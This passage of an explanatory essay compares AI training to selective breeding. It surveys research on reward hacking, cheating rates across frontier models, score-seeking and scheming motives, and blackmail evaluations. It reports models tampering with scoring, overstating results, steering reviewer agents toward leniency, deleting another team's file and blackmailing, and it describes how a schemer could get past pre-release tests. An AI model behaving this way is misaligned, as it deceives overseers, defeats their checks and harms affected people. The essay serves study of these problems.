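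Researchers at Anthropic describe a language model as an actor that can play a vast range of characters, including the helpful assistant. On this view, rewarding a model for cheating on code makes it more likely to play a character who cheats, and such characters tend to do other bad things too.

If that is right, what cheating implies about the character should affect how far misconduct spreads. As this predicts, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misconduct spread much less when they told the model during training that it was allowed to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the highest average rate of misconduct when the model was asked to cheat, but they agreed with a reader that the figures were too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

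The spread from cheating to sabotage resembles the way selection for deeper beaks also lengthens wings, so it fits what breeders know about correlated traits better than it fits the argument about changed circumstances. But beaks and wings change together because some of the same genes affect both, whereas cheating and sabotage may go together in a model because they appear together in human writing.

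Cheating is widespread but far from uniform. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's tests of what models can do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent told to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

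| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, the gap between the top two models means little, but the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Developers' choices probably matter a great deal, as breeders' choices do, because we wouldn't expect such a range if reinforcement learning inevitably produced cheats. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Even so, a more capable model may have a low rate because it can honestly finish tasks that a weaker one can complete only by cheating, and some models may behave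 better because they recognise a test.

Researchers disagree about how well aligned current models are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that overstate what they have achieved. When these agents appoint other AI agents to review their work, they sometimes give instructions that lead to milder reviews. Some misleading write-ups convinced reviewers that had been told to look for that kind of cheating. Evan Hubinger, whose 2019 paper popularised the comparison with evolution in machine learning, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would want after the same reflection.

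These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Redwood Research describes long tasks whose results are hard to check, while Hubinger compares underlying values. Hubinger also wrote before most of the 2026 findings. If training is like breeding, Redwood's observations are more troubling, because a developer who rewards convincing reports may be selecting for exaggeration.

### Do models want the score itself?

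Hardly anyone wants reproductive fitness for its own sake, but an AI might come to want a high score for its own sake. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, whereas a language model can know that something is grading its work. In training, the score also arrives soon after each task.

Training can also favour such a motive. Suppose a coding model's reward depends on passing tests, and the tests are wrong in two of every 100 tasks. A model that tries to write correct code fails those two, while one that seeks a high score passes all 100. If training worked like selection between these two variants, the odds of score-seeking would grow by a factor of 100/98 each round, and score-seeking would go from 1% to 99% in ln(9,801) / ln(100/98) ≈ 455 rounds. The 2% of tasks with wrong tests would teach the model the wrong goal, whereas the coin agent learned the right one because 2% of its levels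 distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) generalise this reasoning. They argue that a motive gains influence over a model if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen that motive. They identify three kinds of system that could do equally well in training. One seeks the score or something closely tied to it. Another, like Carlsmith's schemers, wants something later and scores well in order to get it. The third has a mix of narrower motives and habits, each of which helps it score well in some part of its training.

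If the scoring is flawed, a model whose only goals are the ones its developers intended will score slightly lower than all three. It may still survive, because training can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever trying some cheats that would have raised their scores. Natural selection likewise can't spread a variant that no individual carries. A model that doesn't try such cheats stays closer to what it learned from human writing.

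Developers also test models before releasing them, which adds a second round of selection. They could credibly offer a model a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A model that wants reward should accept, even though accepting shows the developers that it needs retraining. A schemer that wants to be released should refuse, so the test could remove score-seekers and keep schemers. Ofria's programs evolved to get past his test in much the same way, but a schemer could do so deliberately. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the behavioural selection model omits an important influence, how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

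Some evidence suggests that trained AI systems take an interest in how they are scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the main motive of OpenAI's agents in a security incident that July seemed to be to learn how their evaluation calculated scores, rather than to obtain the answers. A model aiming for a high score would have this interest, but so might one that was trying to finish its task but was unsure what counted as finished.

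A model that seeks reward and a model that cares only about the work would both do good work whenever the grader rewarded it, so good behaviour can't show which kind a model is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell them apart. The method is to train a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, then check whether its behaviour changes to match. A model that cared only about the work would have no reason to change its behaviour in response to those beliefs.

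A model that wanted the score would contradict the simplest form of the evolutionary prediction, since it would want exactly what its training measured. Developers would still have a problem, because they want good work and use the score only to get it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares unintended wants of this kind with hunger. People evolved to care a lot about food, but those who can easily get enough have little reason to steal it. Developers could similarly satisfy a model's harmless want if they could do so easily, which would give the model less reason to get around their controls. This would work only if some amount of what the model wanted would be enough for it.

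### Understanding the objective without wanting it

Language models can explain what their developers want from them, whereas no early human could have explained what selection favoured. This understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In one of the blackmail tests, a model observed that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then put its assigned goal first. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

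Teaching a model about good behaviour seems to help. In another of their experiments, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But models trained on more of these documents improved in both respects, so this doesn't show that better recall caused the better behaviour.

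Modern biologists understand fitness and mostly don't pursue it, but that is weak evidence about whether this kind of teaching can work, because they learned about fitness after their main motives had formed. Developers can teach a language model while its motives are still forming.
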